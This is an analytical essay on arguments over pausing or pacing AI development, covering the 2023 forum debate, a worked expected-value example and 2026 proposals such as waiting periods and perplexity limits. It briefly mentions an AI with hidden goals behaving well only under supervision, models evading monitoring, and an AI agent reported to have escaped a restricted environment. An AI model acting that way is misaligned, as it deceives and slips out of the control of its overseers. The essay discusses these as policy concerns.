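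The main argument for pausing was that alignment researchers need more time. Supporters of a surgical pause added that timing matters, because researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones. If Western companies were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the companies could pause for just under two years and still be first. Supporters of a regulator argued that regulators tend to err on the side of caution, which is what people want if a mistake could be fatal. Alexander's example of American drug approval fits this well, since most approved drugs are reasonably safe and people die because of the delays. His nuclear power example is weaker. He wrote that there had been no major American accident since the regulator was created in 1975, but the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in 1979.

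One argument against pausing was that it would create a "compute overhang". Chips would keep improving while companies waited, so companies could train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended. A sudden jump would then replace six months of gradual progress, during which people could have found and fixed problems in simpler systems.

Nora Belrose gave the longest list of objections to a pause. She expected the researchers who care least about safety to move to countries without one, or to run illegal projects on computers there. She also expected other governments to invest heavily to catch up, relations with them to turn hostile, and safety researchers to need official permission for their experiments. Most of these harms depend on some countries ignoring the pause, so they are much weaker objections to one that nearly every country joins. Matthew Barnett had the opposite worry, that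 a pause might work too well and never end. He pointed to temporary bans on other technologies that had become permanent. Quintin Pope feared that rules would concentrate AI in a few large companies, and would support only rules that helped small ones catch up.

### How much the participants learned from each other

Alexander complained that most participants "posted their manifesto and went home". The real arguments took place in the comments under Belrose's essay, where David Manheim and a commenter called Gerald Monroe both appealed to the history of nuclear weapons. Monroe said it proved that pauses fail, because several countries built the bomb, while Manheim said it proved that they can work, because treaties had limited how many did. They agreed about what had happened but defined success differently.

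In another exchange, Belrose argued that alignment was going well because developers had trained language models to refuse harmful requests. Her critics replied that an AI with hidden goals would also behave well in front of people who could switch it off. Both theories predict well-behaved chatbots, so observing more of them can't settle the dispute. Researchers would need to test for something that only one theory predicts, such as a difference between a model's behaviour when it expects supervision and when it doesn't.

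Nobody seems to have polled participants or readers before and after EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. In readers' votes, Elmore's case for public campaigning has 263 points and Belrose's attack on a pause has 141, but readers can value an essay without changing their minds. Belrose's essay also drew 167 comments, by far the most in the series, so a community that mostly feared AI evidently did pay attention to its critic.

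The best record of changed opinions is a list Manheim published. Monroe persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued, and Barnett mostly persuaded him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He was surprised by how misleading the terms were, and concluded that many opponents were attacking something supporters had not proposed. Belrose convinced him that the two sides differed mainly in their predictions and much less in their values, which he found encouraging because he expected evidence to bring the sides together eventually.

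One participant's list can't show how typical he was, but it is unusually good evidence of its kind because he says who persuaded him of what and where he remained unconvinced. Most of his changes of mind were about whether a pause could work and how long it might last. These questions were easier to discuss because nearly all the participants already accepted that AI was dangerous, though Manheim met more people than he had expected who thought AI would be safe by default. People who think the danger is invented, or who mainly distrust AI companies, were hardly represented, so the debate provides little evidence about how to engage them.

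The confusion over definitions also continued after the debate. Astral Codex Ten's later satirical dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, shows a supporter proposing that America and China inspect each other's data centres, while the opponent keeps explaining why America shouldn't pause alone. The dialogue is unfair to opponents, some of whom doubt that inspections would work. But an organiser could prevent the two sides from arguing about different proposals by making everyone comment on the same one-page document, which would state how long the pause would last, who would take part and what conditions would end it.

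### An "anti-debate"

In April 2026 Liv Boeree, a podcaster and former poker champion, published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, and Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House. She used a format designed to make opponents engage with each other. Boeree explains in *Anti-Debate* (2026) that the two men began with an ordinary debate. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own arguments, and work with his opponent to look for a synthesis or a new solution.

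Two parts of this are promising. An opponent who hears his view restated can immediately say whether the restatement is accurate, which might have prevented the confusion over forecasting in Scott Alexander's exchange about *AI as Normal Technology*. And someone who attacks his own case knows where it is weak, which an outside devil's advocate may not. But he also has a reason to choose objections he can already answer, so it would be better to let his opponent judge whether the objections are serious.

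The prompt was less promising. Boeree asked whether it was time for the government to regulate, or whether AI was "better left in the hands of the market and tech CEOs". Someone who wants a ban on one kind of research and no other rules would struggle to choose, as would Sacks, who wants courts to punish companies for harm. Regulation also covers much more than a pause, so two people could agree on audits and still disagree completely about whether to pause.

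Boeree's announcement does not mention any joint proposal or change of mind. She called the format experimental and asked viewers whom they had found more compelling, but nobody replied on the Effective Altruism Forum. Replies couldn't have shown that viewers had changed their minds anyway, because she hadn't asked what they thought beforehand. The anti-debate is a sensible idea, but nobody has measured its benefit. A modest test would be easy to run. Half the audience could watch only the ordinary debate and half the full recording, and then everyone could restate both positions for the debaters to mark.

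### When feasibility isn't the crux

People who argue about a pause spend much of their time on whether it would hold, but this may change nobody's mind. In an invented example, Maya and Tom both give a pause a 30% chance of holding. Both think the delay would do 0.1% as much harm as a catastrophe, whether or not the pause held. Maya thinks a pause that holds would cut the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, while Tom thinks it would cut it by 0.05 percentage points. If both want to minimize expected harm, Maya would favor a pause with any chance of holding above 2%, and Tom would oppose even one that was certain to hold.

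Because they measure the cost of delay against a catastrophe, they can compare it directly with the reduction in risk. The delay is as bad as an extra 0.1-point chance of catastrophe. They should support the pause if

chance of holding × reduction in risk > cost of delay.

| | Expected reduction at a 30% chance of holding | Reduction if it is sure to hold | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1.5 points | 5 points | 0.1 points |
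| Tom | 0.015 points | 0.05 points | 0.1 points |

Maya supports the pause and Tom opposes it. If an engineer proved that inspectors could catch every violation, neither would change their mind, so feasibility is not the crux between them. Bad news about feasibility could still change Maya's mind, because she would stop supporting the pause if its chance of holding fell below 2% (0.1 divided by 5). Tom would oppose it however likely it was to hold.

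Maya's and Tom's numbers are close to those of real people. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate ended with median risk estimates of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. The 5-point reduction Maya expects from a pause would remove a quarter of the first figure. The 0.05-point reduction Tom expects would remove about two fifths of the second, so he thinks a pause would remove a larger share of a much smaller risk. Two people like this could spend a year on methods for monitoring chips and make no progress on their main disagreement, which is about the size of the risk.

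The example changes if a failed pause does harm, as Belrose predicted. Suppose Maya comes to believe that a failed pause would *raise* the risk by 3 points. With a 70% chance of failure and a 30% chance of lowering the risk by 5 points, a pause would on average raise the risk by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6 points. She would then oppose it, but proof that it would hold would change her mind. Feasibility is therefore a crux for people who fear both AI and a botched pause, which may be why it dominated the forum debate.

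The same calculation shows how a change in values alone can change someone's position on a pause. Suppose Tom keeps all his forecasts but decides that he has been giving too little weight to future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe. If a catastrophe now seems ten times as bad to him, the relative loss from delay falls from 0.1 to 0.01 points. That is less than the 0.015 points he expects to gain from the pause, so he now supports it.

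Weighing the harm of a delay also requires forecasts, such as how many lives a medical AI would save next year, and not just values. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but he thought a world without AI had an over 50% chance of ruin or severe decline within a century, most likely through engineered diseases. Anyone who shares these estimates has a reason to want a short pause but fear a permanent one. Asking people for each estimate separately would show where they disagree, although many would find it strange to put a number on a catastrophe.

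### The proposals of late 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the American government for tools to slow AI down if necessary, as Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. People who disagree about the danger can support such a request, because having the tools doesn't commit anyone to using them. Alexander argued similarly in 2023 that a government could begin negotiating a treaty and sign it only if enough others did.

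Amodei's November plan lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. For the speed limit, he suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait.

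On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to set these limits. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

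Each proposal contains a quantity that people can estimate, and critics began doing so within days. Gould and Bostock (2026) put Amodei's wait into the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up research, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two".

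The model's exact numbers are doubtful, since changing one setting in an earlier version moved a key date by two decades. But a simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. Häggström supposes that six generations of Claude models follow once self-improvement takes off, and six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Both calculations show that the wait can't provide the year or two unless it is much longer or other parts of the plan add time. They don't refute the whole plan, because the wait is only one part of it and Amodei called the 14-day version an experiment.

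### An argument about a measuring instrument

OpenAI's limits need a measure of capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Suppose a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss for each word is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so the losses are 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 2, and the perplexity is 2², or 4, as if the model had chosen between four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so the proposed limit is a minimum perplexity.

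Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures, though they would help competitors see where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Kokotajlo, a frequent critic, thanking Pachocki for publishing them. Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks to using perplexity as a limit.

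Kaplan's main objection was that perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on a general measure of capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also objected that companies could make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries more risk of misaligned behaviour.

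The *AI 2027* team also responded quickly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of cheating. A developer could build an excellent model that gives every word containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would be infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worried that companies would stockpile better training methods during the slowdown and use them all at once afterwards, which is the 2023 overhang argument applied to methods instead of chips. They still supported the limit, because some delay is better than none and a third party could improve the rules later.

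Vladimir Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that freely downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into improvements the limit didn't restrict.

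This exchange went unusually well. Pachocki had already listed the problem with reinforcement learning, and Kaplan put numbers on it. Kaplan suggested also tracking how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, independently calls for attention to the last of these and to whether monitoring is improving. Nobody had to agree on the chance of extinction first. But everyone involved already wanted to slow AI down and was discussing how to measure that, so the exchange didn't give Sacks a reason to support a slowdown or Häggström a reason to accept less than a stop.

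### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of the remaining disputes would suit an adversarial collaboration or a rival team:

| Disputed question | A possible test |
|---|---|
| How much does a waiting period slow research? | Anthropic compares its research output during each 14-day wait with output just before and after |
| Can companies disguise a model's perplexity? | One team hides a strong model's abilities and another tries to find them |
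| Does alignment research need the most advanced models? | Teams attempt the same safety problems with older and newer models |
| Does a company that slows down alone lose its position? | Compare its customers, staff and models with its rivals' before and after |

The last question bears on Sacks's suggestion that companies should slow down on their own. OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent got out of a restricted environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying this came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI published this claim while arguing for common rules, so outsiders would want to see the figures. Sacks has a good point if the setback was small, but a careful company can't be expected to bear a large one for long.

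Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is partly about whether Amodei wants to hold back competitors, which no study will settle to everyone's satisfaction. It is easier to investigate whether his rules would hold them back, and the answer may differ from rule to rule. Audits and resident evaluators would probably take up a larger share of a small company's budget than a large one's. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would mostly slow the leaders and let others catch up. Someone who shares Pope's fear of concentrated power could reasonably oppose the audits and evaluators but support the waiting period. The rules could also favour large companies and still reduce the danger, so proof that they favour large companies wouldn't settle whether they reduce the danger.

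Europe may provide some evidence on liability as the alternative, since its strict product liability rules start on 9 December. Researchers can then see whether companies take more care once they have to pay for harm. They will learn less about catastrophes, because liability gives a company no extra reason to prevent a disaster if it expects that nobody would survive to sue. Someone who thinks AI causes only ordinary accidents can be content with liability, so this part of the dispute again depends on how large the danger is.

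Congress may legislate before any of these tests are finished. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both houses in January and may pass a law despite the White House's lack of enthusiasm. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside Anthropic received Amodei's plan coolly.

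The hardest factual question is how long researchers need to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making it safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research at once and negotiate an international deal. No experiment can establish in advance how many years it will take. It is also uncertain whether China would agree to a deal, but diplomats could find out more by asking, and the American and Chinese governments have already set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

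Lifland has said he would resume development, as slowly as possible, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Negotiators could tell whether talks had failed, but it is much less clear what would convince Anthropic that safe development is impossible. Amodei and a critic such as Häggström could start an adversarial collaboration by each writing down which results from the next models would count as evidence for or against the possibility of safe development.
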